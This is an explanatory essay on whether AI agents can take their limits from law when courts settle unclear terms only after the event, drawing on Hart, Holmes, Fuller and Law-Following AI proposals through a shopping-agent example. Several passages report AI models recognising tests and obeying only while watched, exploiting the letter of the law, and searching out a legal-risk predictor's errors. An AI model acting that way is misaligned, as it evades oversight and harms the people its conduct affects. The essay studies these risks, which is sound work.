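# Whether an AI can act on predicted court rulings when law is settled only after the fact

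## Why courts settle the meaning of legal terms after the event

Some researchers propose that an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks such as booking or buying on a person's behalf, should take the limits on its conduct from existing law. They argue that people disagree about moral theory, while statutes and court decisions already protect property and consent in a form that people live by. The proposal is easiest to follow in clear cases, where competent lawyers agree how the law applies. In unclear cases, those lawyers reasonably disagree, and often nobody can give an authoritative answer until one person has acted, another has sued, and a court has decided the dispute (adjudication). One suggestion is that an agent that must act before the ruling should predict how a court would rule and hold back if the prediction is unfavorable. A precursor of this idea is the prediction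 theory of law, associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which holds that a statement of legal duty is itself a forecast of what courts will do.

Careless drafting leaves some legal questions open. Others arise from language itself, however careful the drafter is, and legislatures leave many more open on purpose.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his essay "Verifiability" (1945). In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define his term: a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds one. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have never had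 to decide whether such a creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and their past use of "cat" doesn't settle it.

Open texture differs from ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has separate meanings. Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, gives the example of a regulation of "banks", which without context might concern lenders or the sides of rivers. A vague word has one meaning with unclear limits, so people who know what "blue" means and can see the colour still hesitate over some shades. Waismann thought that more exact rules could cure vagueness. In an example from Shapiro and Roberts, people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. This doesn't work for open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise. For most of history, for example, the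 woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so speakers had no reason to say which of the two facts made her the "mother". They assumed, without noticing, that the two went together, until reproductive medicine separated them.

Philosophers dispute how far open texture extends. Waismann applied the idea to "gold", imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many later philosophers would answer that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, so science will eventually settle the odd cases. That reply offers little help with law, because "vehicle" and "consent" have no such underlying nature for science to discover. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, finds that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If a word's application to a new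 case is unclear, there may be no answer, or there may be one that speakers have yet to discover. This distinction matters to a theory of law, but it matters less to someone who has to act now, because they lack the answer either way.

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the problem into legal theory in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), where he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the settled applications the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, nobody can deduce the result from the wording, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted Waismann's term "open texture" and explained that lawyers cannot solve the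 problem by adding rules of interpretation, because those rules also consist of general words that need interpreting.

Hart thought that law is mostly certain. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that he was answering the American legal realists, a school of the early twentieth century. Some of them had studied difficult appeals and concluded that legal rules settle very little. Hart replied that they had wrongly treated these unusual cases as representative of law as a whole.

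The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller then challenged the idea that words have a core of settled meaning. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule covered it, and he argued that nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, a reader cannot always recognise a clear case from the rule's words alone, because an unusual enough setting can make it unclear whether even the plainest word applies.

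Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from a real prosecution, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a federal statute of 1919 made it a crime to transport a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. Congress had defined the term to include any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", but judges still disagreed about what the definition covered. The lower courts held that it included an aeroplane, and the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Holmes, held that it did not.

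### Rules and standards

Legislatures also choose how much of a law's meaning to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when officials fix their content. They fix most of a rule's content before anyone acts, so a driver who passes a sign reading 50 knows the limit. With a standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, a court fixes most of the content afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver on a particular wet road was careful enough. The distinction does not depend on length or detail, since a rule can be four words long and a standard can list a dozen factors for the judge to weigh.

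The choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on who has to work out the law's content, and when. A rule usually takes more work to write, because the legislature must investigate the conduct first. A standard takes more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires, which favours rules. When the same act recurs millions of times a year, a rule saves far more work than it takes to write. When situations are rare or differ a great deal, a legislature writing a rule would have to settle cases that may never arise.

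Hart's explanation is more about foresight than cost. In *The Concept of Law*, he wrote that lawmakers are "men, not gods". They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than the convenience of motorists, but had not decided whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. A rule written in advance for that case would settle it "in the dark". Legislatures can make a firm rule against killing because few other facts about a killing change people's view of it, and the main exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to list. By contrast, whether driving is careful depends on many facts, and no single one dominates. Krištofík also mentions that legislators who cannot agree on precise words may still agree on vague ones.

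A legislature sometimes reduces the uncertainty of a broad standard by having an agency define it. It may require "safe systems of work", for instance, but delay penalties until the agency has specified what counts as safe in each industry. The standard of reasonable care has no such intermediate step. People must meet it before anyone has officially defined it, and as Hart observed, they may learn what it required only when a court tells them they fell short. Businesses routinely face this uncertainty. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) uses the European Union's AI Act to illustrate how organisations have to plan their compliance before the law's meaning is settled.

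### Property, authorization and consent

The words that matter most to a law-abiding software agent are among these unsettled terms. In England, Parliament defined "property" in the Theft Act 1968 as including "money and all other property, real or personal", along with "other intangible property". The definition uses the word it defines, and readers must work out which intangible things qualify.

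In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to access a computer "without authorization", and it lets some injured parties sue as well. Congress defined a related phrase, "exceeds authorized access", but not "authorization" itself. It is therefore unclear from the text whether a computer's owner can withhold authorization with a password barrier, a letter, or a sentence in terms of use that few people read.

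The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. This rules out consent by silence, among other things, but courts must still decide whether consent is freely given when a person needs the service on offer.

All three words are clear in many cases. A pickpocket takes property without consent, and a thief who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization. Each statute therefore protects something definite, but its wording does not specify the limits of that protection.

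### How rulings reach back

A legislature normally writes rules for the future, while a court decides what the law required when a past event took place. In the research project COHUBICOL's retelling of Hart's example, a person arrives at the park on a scooter, reads the sign banning vehicles, reasons that the ban is probably meant for things that endanger passers-by, and rides in. A police officer then issues a fine. If the rider contests it and a judge holds that a scooter is a vehicle, the holding applies to a ride that took place before anyone had decided the point. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), the US Supreme Court stated the general principle that when a court construes a statute, it declares what the statute meant before the decision as well as after it.

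Courts settle the meaning of legal terms after the event because the two sides are in a dispute about something one of them has already done, and a ruling about future conduct alone would not resolve it. Older lawyers justified the practice by maintaining that judges only find the law and never make it. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin called this a "childish fiction", and the practice does not depend on it.

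In criminal cases the main limit is fair notice, the principle that people must be able to learn in advance what the law punishes. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to create crimes retroactively, and *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) extended much of that protection to courts' new readings of old statutes. In March 1960 two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore that did not serve Black customers there. They stayed when the manager asked them to leave, and the police arrested them. The trespass statute punished entry after the owner had given notice forbidding it, but no notice had barred the students from entering. South Carolina's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the statute to cover staying after a request to leave. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state court may not apply a new reading to past conduct if that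 reading was "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the law when the defendants acted.

*Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) showed how much this leaves unprotected. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in May 1994, and the victim died fifteen months later. Under an old common-law rule, nobody could be guilty of murder if the victim survived for more than a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his murder conviction. The US Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, reasoning that medicine had made the rule obsolete and many other states had already dropped it, so its end was no great surprise. Justice Scalia dissented, objecting that a legislature could not have done to Rogers what the judges did.

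The test in both cases is whether the ruling was a surprise, and someone who acts when the law is unclear can rarely claim that it was. If competent lawyers were already divided between two readings of a statute, a ruling that adopts one of them is hardly unexpected. The doctrine also developed in cases about punishment, and it gives much less protection to defendants in ordinary civil suits over money.

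Courts occasionally announce a new interpretation for the future only. In 1932 the US Supreme Court let Montana's courts do this in a dispute over freight charges, so the old reading governed shipments already made. Federal courts experimented with the technique for some decades, but the Supreme Court largely ended this, for criminal cases in 1987 and for civil cases in 1993. Britain's highest court accepted in 2005 that it might limit a ruling this way in an exceptional case, but declined to do so in the case before it. Courts are reluctant partly because a litigant who persuades a court to correct the law, but still loses under the old version, has paid to litigate a change that benefits only other people.

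Most people also can't get a ruling before they act. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a paper that applies Hart's theory to the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, points out that US federal courts may not give advisory opinions, which answer legal questions outside a real dispute. A party to a real dispute can ask a court to declare its rights before it acts, but that takes as long as any other lawsuit. The paper also describes how courts decide more and more cases about a phrase until people can judge with some confidence where a new situation falls among them. The first person to act in a new kind of case supplies its facts and bears the risk of an unfavorable ruling, which then helps guide people who act later.

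### The shopping agent

Suppose a woman asks a software agent to buy running shoes from an online shop where she has an account, and gives it permission to log in as her. The shop's terms of use, which she accepted when she opened the account, forbid automated agents. The agent would use her password, see only what she could see, and pay full price with her card.

It is unclear whether the agent may log in to the customer's account. She has agreed to let the agent use it. The shop has agreed to let her use its website but has said in writing that it does not want agents there. The shop owns the servers, while the account is in some sense hers. A lawyer for the shop would argue that only the shop can authorize access to its computers, and that it has refused. A lawyer for the customer would answer that she is authorized, that the agent is merely her tool, and that breaking a term in a contract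 differs from breaking into a computer. Both arguments are reasonable. The case resembles that of "mother" because when Congress wrote "without authorization" in 1986, the person with permission to use an account was ordinarily the one at the keyboard, so nobody needed to say which of the two facts mattered.

The login would be clearly illegal if the agent had stolen the password, and clearly legal if the shop's terms welcomed agents. As things stand, the law is unclear, and the agent has a few seconds to go ahead, refuse, or ask its user a question. The shop may notice the visit in its records weeks later, or never. It may do nothing, block the account, or sue, as some companies have begun to do over software agents. If it sues, the two sides may settle without resolving the legal question. Otherwise a trial court will rule, and the loser may appeal. The students in *Bouie* waited four years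 for a final ruling, and Rogers waited seven.

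## Proposals to take an AI's limits from the law

Researchers call an agent intent-aligned if it reliably does what its user means it to do. Such an agent is useful to its user, even if the user is committing fraud. Developers can add ethical limits that no user can override, which researchers call value-alignment, but then someone has to choose the ethics. In the running-shoe example, an intent-aligned agent would log in to the shop because the customer asked it to, while a value-aligned agent would do what its developer thinks is right about terms of use. Several legal scholars propose that the agent instead decide based on whether logging in is legal. They have written more about why the law is a better basis for the decision than about what the agent should do when lawyers disagree on what is legal.

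### Statutes and opinions as training data

Developers train an AI system on a limited set of situations and rely on it to choose well in others, because nobody can list the right action for every situation in advance. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) points out that people who draft contracts and statutes face the same difficulty. They partly rely on standards such as reasonable care, which others learn from decided cases and extend to new ones. The paper proposes that AI systems learn standards the same way, from statutes and court opinions. An opinion in a negligence case, for example, records what a driver did on a wet road and whether the court thought it careful enough.

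Nay argues that law gives developers a way to tell which answers are right when they train a model, because it offers "verifiable resolutions": a court opinion ultimately settles a legal question, and where no opinion exists, developers can ask legal experts. Other researchers have suggested taking an AI's values from surveys, labels that people attach to "ethical" situations, or the developers' own beliefs. In Nay's view, none of these is an authoritative way to combine people's preferences. He accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power, but considers it the most legitimate source available.

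The argument works better for training than for action, because developers train a model on disputes that courts have already decided. In an unclear case, no court has ruled yet and the experts disagree. Even if a model learned from thousands of decided disputes about access to computers, its prediction about the shoe shop could still be only a guess.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law should be easier for a model to learn than ethics under three training methods. In supervised learning, a model learns from approved examples, and published case reports contain a great many. In reinforcement learning, it learns from grades on its own attempts. This requires graders who agree, and Boeglin thinks lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics. In inverse reinforcement learning, a model infers a goal by watching someone pursue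 it. A model couldn't reliably learn ethics by watching ordinary people, because they often behave badly. But if law is a prophecy of what courts will do, as Holmes claimed, a model could learn it by watching judges.

Boeglin's evidence for this is fairly thin. To show that lawyers agree, he notes that US federal appeals judges affirm over 90% of district court decisions. But appeals judges defer to trial judges on many points, so this rate probably overstates how often the two would independently reach the same answer. He also mentions mounting evidence that AI has a superhuman capacity to predict case outcomes, but the passage he refers back to cites a 2017 study of the US Supreme Court, which he describes as having "some success".

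Boeglin acknowledges that a legal system, unlike philosophy, must eventually answer whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, though its answer may come only after the event. He doesn't think hard legal questions are much of an obstacle, because an AI system would use the law to guide its own conduct and would not make binding decisions in other people's disputes. But a late answer causes the most trouble for those who need the law to guide their own conduct. A judge in a hard case has arguments from both sides and months to consider them, while the shopping agent has a few seconds, and its user or developer may have to pay if it is wrong.

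### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They worry most about governments replacing officials with henchmen, since a human official may balk at an unlawful order or fear prosecution for obeying it. Earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and cases directly. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights, and require developers to build agents to meet those duties.

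O'Keefe and colleagues cite a controversy from early 2024 in their case for taking an AI's limits from law rather than morality. Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to show a range of people, and it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Critics concluded that Google employees were building their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think people are right to worry about a small group of developers choosing values for everyone.

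O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues later held a workshop at the University of Cambridge. Their report on it, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), lists four advantages of law: legitimacy, authoritativeness, precision and resolvability. They consider law more legitimate than a developer's ethics because elected legislatures enact it. It is authoritative because lawyers largely agree that it is found in constitutions, statutes and case law, while nobody has a comparable list of sources for morality. They consider it more precise because even a clumsy legal prohibition usually makes clearer demands than a moral one. Disagreements about law are also easier to resolve, since people can take them to a court with the power to settle them.

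The claim that law is more precise than morality fits rules better than standards. Standards of reasonableness appear throughout the law, as acknowledged in the same proceedings, and "take reasonable care" is hardly more exact than many moral maxims. For such standards, the case for using law rests mainly on resolvability, meaning that courts can settle what a vague law requires but not what a vague moral principle requires. Yet courts do this too late to guide the act itself. An agent facing unclear law is therefore in much the same position as one facing a contested moral principle, except that a court may later rule on what it did, and the agent can try to predict that ruling.

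### Own judgment or a predicted ruling

O'Keefe and colleagues end their article with ten research questions. The fourth is how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to violate the law. O'Keefe had sketched an answer in a 2022 blog post, which Boeglin reproduces. The agent never does anything clearly illegal. If an act may be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI counsellor all the relevant information, without slanting it, and asks what legal consequences to expect. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to its user. Unclear law therefore doesn't rule out an act, and the agent logs in if the shoes are worth more to the customer than the expected damages.

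The 2025 article by O'Keefe and colleagues is stricter. Its law-following agent "refrains from taking actions that it believes would violate" the laws that apply to it, so it needs a way to form that belief. The article considers two main options, one of which is for the agent to rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases. But the agent might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, which could unsettle the legal order if many agents did the same. It might also conclude that the law has no answer.

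The second option, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "more intuitively appealing", is for the agent to follow its prediction of how a court would rule. This leaves human judges with the authority to interpret the law. An agent that had concluded that no website owner can ever exclude automated visitors would still hold back if it expected judges to disagree. They add that this option does not depend on the prediction theory of law. Even if Holmes was wrong about what law is, a forecast may be a sensible guide for someone who has to act before the law is clear.

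They then raise several difficulties, one of which is that some legal rules bind a government but almost never come before a judge. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises on questions of this kind. An agent working for the executive branch would therefore often have no ruling to predict. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law-following design matters most in government, partly because immunity rules protect officials from being sued. A defender could reply that the agent should predict what a court would hold if it heard the case, but the agent would have few past rulings to learn from and no ruling to check its prediction against.

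An agent could also improve its prospects in court without changing the act being judged, for example by bribing or intimidating a judge, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to pardon it. None of this would make the act legal, so O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent take such possibilities into account. They compare the agent to a federal court applying unsettled state law, which makes an *Erie* guess, a prediction of how the state's highest court would rule. In an example they take from the law professor Stephen Sachs, a federal court could not properly base its guess on the fact that the swing justice takes bribes.

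With this restriction, the agent predicts what an honest court would decide on the true facts, rather than what will actually happen. Crimes against the court are easy to leave out, but lawful influences can also affect the outcome. The shoe shop may never look at its records or may be unable to afford a lawsuit, and the judge may usually side with companies. A forecast of whether the customer will lose in court would include all of this. The shop's carelessness and lack of money have no bearing on whether the login is legal. The judge's outlook is harder to dismiss, because courts settle unclear law partly through the views of particular judges, and a good lawyer would mention it to a client. Deciding which influences count is itself a legal judgment, and someone has to make it before the predictor can produce a number.

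### Forecasts and reasons

The proceedings of the August 2025 Cambridge workshop describe judgment prediction as a crucial task for law-following AI, but add that the legal system also depends on explanations. Explanations are also needed for Question 4, where O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law or merely rationalising what it wants to do. If the shopping agent reports only a 30% chance that a court would find the login unlawful, nobody can tell which it has done.

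One possible remedy is an argument graph, which represents legal arguments as symbols and shows how each one supports or undermines a conclusion, so a reader can check the reasoning step by step. Researchers have built such graphs for areas including US trade secret law and the rules on who owns a wild animal, and some are now trying to combine them with language models.

Workshop participants also discussed a weakness in the data Nay and Boeglin rely on. Judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions, so an opinion may present tidier reasoning than the judge actually used. This is a bigger problem for a model meant to learn how judges reason than for one that only has to predict who wins, since the second can learn from the facts and the result.

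Sometimes an agent would have to predict what a jury would decide. The proceedings describe a study of how people judge whether someone was negligent in failing to take a precaution. Human jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour the opposite. Language models had the same bias, which is encouraging if they are used to predict jury decisions. Some scholars object that human behaviour is too low a standard for AI, which can and should outperform people at many tasks. That objection concerns how the law should judge AI agents, but an agent that has to predict today's juries can't act on a standard those juries haven't adopted.

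### Strict obedience and the power of one judge

In Question 7 of their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent may take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. They think the answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. People don't expect one another to comply perfectly with every law, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. If every agent avoided every doubtful act, courts would have fewer chances to say what the law allows. They do not say in the article how likely it must be that an action is illegal before the agent has to refrain from it.

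Participants at the workshop compared law-following agents with perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law in question, as many do with traffic laws. The workshop proceedings mention research on what would happen if authorities moved from occasionally enforcing the European Union's data protection rules to automatically monitoring the whole internet. Rules that they now rarely enforce would begin to constrain behavior, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. An agent that obeyed every such rule would have a similar effect without any regulator.

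Question 9 concerns the concentration of power. When a trial judge adopts an eccentric reading of a statute, the damage is usually limited because other people can wait for an appeal or take a different view. If every law-following agent had to adopt the ruling, one judge could change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. Judges would face more pressure, and even honest judges' mistakes would spread further. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents go first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from across the country. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels.

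Prediction might reduce this danger, depending on which court the agent predicts. An agent that forecasts the nearest trial court would follow the eccentric judge, while one that forecasts the highest court could treat that judge's ruling as weak evidence and barely change its estimate. But many agents are copies of the same model, so they would make the same errors about what the highest court will do. Whoever trained the predictor would then hold part of the power over their conduct.

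### Interpretation in place of prediction

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Boeglin and O'Keefe, treat law-following as one part of a wider field they call legal alignment. They suggest developers could also train AI systems to interpret instructions by the methods lawyers use, or borrow legal arrangements such as the limits on an employee's authority to act for an employer. They regard compliance with law as a minimum that an agent could meet while still behaving badly.

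Kolt and colleagues list several choices a developer has to make before an agent can follow the law, including which country's law applies, which areas of law count, and how the agent should interpret them. The method of interpretation can decide cases. An agent that follows a statute's wording would keep Fuller's memorial truck out of the park, while one that follows its purpose might let the truck in. An agent that predicts rulings would adopt whatever method it expects the judges to use, but judges use different methods, so the developer would still have to choose which judges to predict.

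Kolt and colleagues admit that law is often ambiguous and contested, but they reply that all rules written in ordinary language have this problem, including the principles that developers write for their models. Legal systems at least have partial remedies, such as precedent and the canons of interpretation, which are accepted guidelines for reading legal texts. To show how an AI system could use these remedies, Kolt and colleagues imagine one whose only standing instruction is "respect privacy" and which is asked to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The system would look for similar past cases and consider what the instruction was meant to achieve.

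This is a fair answer to someone who would prefer a short list of ethical principles, since such a list comes with even fewer tools for resolving doubt, but it is less useful to the shopping agent. Hart had already observed that rules of interpretation need interpreting too, and lawyers who use the same methods still disagree in unclear cases. Kolt and colleagues in effect rely on the agent's own legal judgment, the option that worried O'Keefe and colleagues, and use professional methods to constrain it. Those methods should prevent many of the wilder conclusions, but the agent must still choose when two orthodox readings compete.

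### What developers tell their models

AI companies already give their models some instructions about law. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. It also ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for its model Claude took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. The revised 2026 constitution does not incorporate those texts but is meant to give Claude more guidance on conflicts between values.

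An instruction to comply with applicable laws does not by itself help with the shoe shop, because the lawyers disagree about what the applicable law requires. Kolt and colleagues find that developers generally give models few robust tools for resolving ambiguity, even ambiguity in the developers' own principles. The guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" is a handful of short scenarios. Kolt and colleagues also complain that outsiders can't see what part, if any, the law plays in the design of widely used systems. They think developers do not yet generally design AI systems to comply with the law, despite the written instructions to do so.

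An AI agent can also ask its user. When OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 that could make purchases, the company said the agent would request permission before taking consequential actions. Boeglin thinks this is wise for an early product but unworkable in the long run, because users aren't always available and constant questions make an assistant less useful. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, similarly requires an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations to ordinarily ask before acting. Asking can settle what the user wants, including whether the customer accepts the risk of a lawsuit to get the shoes, but she can't tell her agent whether the shop has the right to keep it out.

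### Letter, spirit and the predictor

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal part of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Spain and the United Kingdom already do this for certain investment funds. Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the technical part, because O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that developers can instil obedience to law more easily than ethical values. Researchers have found that capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it, so an agent might obey the law only while someone is watching.

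O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this criticism. They write that current techniques offer no strong guarantee that an agent will follow the law, and they defend law mainly as more legitimate and easier to argue about than ethics. The criticism still applies to anyone who hopes that prediction will solve the problem, because an agent can forecast a ruling accurately and then ignore it.

Hernandez Delgado also argues that the proposal leaves open the basic question of whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows only the letter will look for the nearest act that the wording does not forbid. If the law prohibited logging in to a shop that had told the agent to stay away, the agent might avoid reading the shop's messages. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgment. That brings back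 the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

Prediction offers a partial answer to this dilemma. An agent can forecast what judges will take a law's purpose to be without taking a side on the contested moral question, much as an atheist can report what a church teaches. But the forecast will be least certain in unclear cases, where the agent most needs it, and the problem with the letter of the law can recur. Suppose an agent considers a thousand ways to complete a purchase and discards those its predictor rates as legally risky. The remaining options will include any illegal ones that the predictor has wrongly rated as safe. The harder the agent searches for a profitable option rated as safe, the more likely it is to find one of those mistakes.

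## Philosophical arguments about treating law as a prediction of rulings

Boeglin's suggestion that a model could learn the law by watching judges relies on Holmes's view that a legal duty is a forecast of what courts will do. On that view, an agent that predicts rulings accurately knows its legal duties. If the view is wrong, the agent could predict every ruling correctly and still be mistaken about what it owes the shoe shop.

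### The bad man

Holmes's argument in *The Path of the Law* (1897) starts from the fact that judges can call on the whole power of the state to enforce their decisions. People pay lawyers to predict when they risk facing that power. Even choosing which facts to mention involves a forecast. A lawyer doesn't tell the court that his client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because he foresees that the hat won't affect the ruling.

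Holmes thought that words with moral overtones, such as "duty" and "malice", confuse this work. To keep law and morality apart, he imagined a bad man who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. His argument has four steps:

1. A bad man has as much reason as a good one to avoid the force of the state.
2. He cares about nothing else, so whatever he needs to know is the law with morality removed.
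3. He needs to know what the courts are likely to do.
4. A legal duty is therefore "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for doing, or failing to do, a certain thing.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a sensible way to study law. Step 4 is a definition that doesn't follow from them. A student who cares only about passing an arithmetic test wants to know which answers the examiner will accept, but the sum of seven and five is not a prediction about the examiner. Holmes may not have meant the definition as strictly as he stated it. He asked his audience to ignore "other and greater things" only for the moment, to learn the law. Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish.

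The bad man's view has the awkward consequence that taking property lawfully differs little from taking it wrongfully. Holmes asked what difference it makes to such a man whether he pays a fine or a tax of the same amount. Some statutes let a person or a government take someone's property lawfully if they pay its value, and someone who takes property wrongfully and can't return it also has to pay its value. Leaving criminal law aside, Holmes could think of only two other legal differences between the cases, both of which he considered minor. Similarly, he said the duty to keep a contract meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay damages. He made an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court orders someone to act and can imprison them for refusing.

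An agent built on this view, like the one O'Keefe sketched in 2022, would treat the shop's rights as a list of prices for violating them. But people who want AI systems to respect property and consent usually want the owner's refusal to stop the agent, even if its user would gladly pay.

### The judge's own decision

Hart's simplest objection to the prediction theory, in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, is that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as her guide and the breach as her reason. Whether judges usually punish such breaches is irrelevant to what she is doing. If the judge in the shoe-shop case took Holmes literally and asked what the law was, the answer would be whatever she was about to decide, which would not help her decide. She could try to predict the appeal court's ruling instead, but its judges would face the same problem, and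 so on up to the highest court, which has no higher court to predict.

Forecasters also need legal rules to know whose decisions to predict. In his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argues that a court exists only because rules give certain people the power to decide disputes. Without those rules, nothing would distinguish a judge's decision from a passer-by's. An agent therefore has to know some law before it can predict any.

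These objections seem decisive against the claim that all law is prediction, but they weaken the proposal for AI agents much less. Hart accepted that the theory might describe statements about the law by private individuals and their advisers, and the shopping agent is in their position. The objection about judges would become more serious if judges began to consult the same predictors. A judge who was unsure what "authorization" meant might follow a model's forecast. Developers might then train the next model on her ruling as though it were independent evidence, and the forecasts would become more accurate because judges were copying them.

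### Scorer's discretion

Some people defend the prediction theory by arguing that, because nobody can overrule a supreme court, the law is what the court says it is. Hart answers with the example of a game such as cricket, where players can keep score themselves and mostly agree. If they then appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final, he may be careless or drunk and record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake, because his job was to apply the scoring rule.

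Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game can't make a mistake, and players who talk about the score can only be predicting what he will say. In ordinary cricket, a player who says that her side has 40 runs is applying the scoring rule unofficially. If the scorer writes down 39, her figure doesn't count, but it would be absurd to call it a failed prediction of what he would write. Similarly, a lawyer may believe that the shoe-shop login is lawful and still expect the court to rule against her client.

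The comparison works best in clear cases, where a rule has a settled core and the scorer can plainly get it wrong. Hart acknowledges that courts have more freedom than scorers in unclear cases, and that their choices matter more because later courts treat them as precedents. Even then, judges have to choose among answers they can defend from the legal materials, so they are not playing scorer's discretion.

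This suggests that an agent should apply the law directly in clear cases and use its predictor only in unclear ones. If it relied on predictions in every case, it would copy the courts' plain mistakes. Suppose a trial judge regularly excused one kind of obvious theft. An agent could predict this accurately, but the theft would still be illegal. But the agent must first decide which cases are clear. As in Fuller's truck example, an unusual setting can make even a plain word doubtful, so the agent has to use its own legal judgment before it makes any forecast.

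### Accepting a rule as a reason

More broadly, Hart complained that the prediction theory describes law only from the outside. People in a certain town might go to the cinema every week, and men there might take off their hats in church. Both happen regularly, but only the second follows a rule. Men who accept the rule treat it as a reason to take off their hats, and they criticise those who don't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who only recorded behaviour and predicted hostile reactions would miss the difference between a habit and a rule.

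People who accept a rule need not think about it each time they follow it. A chess player can move a piece correctly without reciting the rules, and a baby might happen to push the same piece to the same square. According to Hart, only the player has followed a rule, and the evidence is that she would justify the move by the rule if challenged and would object if her opponent broke it. Hart admits that people can fake this evidence. Developers have a similar problem when they want to know whether an agent respects the law or only happens to stay within it, because the behavior and stated reasons they can observe could both mislead them.

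### When a court gets the law wrong

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that hard cases generally have right answers, even when competent lawyers disagree about them. A judge finds the answer by asking which principles best fit and justify the community's earlier legal decisions. On this view, a court that reaches a different answer is mistaken, even if no higher court corrects it. An agent that accurately predicted that court's ruling and treated it as the law would therefore be wrong about the law.

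In *Adjudication and the Law*, Endicott (2007) examines a case that Dworkin invented. Eleven companies carelessly supply the same harmful drug, which injures a patient named Mrs Sorenson. Any company would have to compensate her if she could prove that she took its pills, but they all sold the drug in generic form and she can't prove whose she took. Her lawyers ask each company to pay in proportion to its share of the market, on the principle that those who profit from an enterprise should also bear its costs. The companies reply that nobody is liable for an injury without proof that they caused it. California's highest court accepted a similar claim in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

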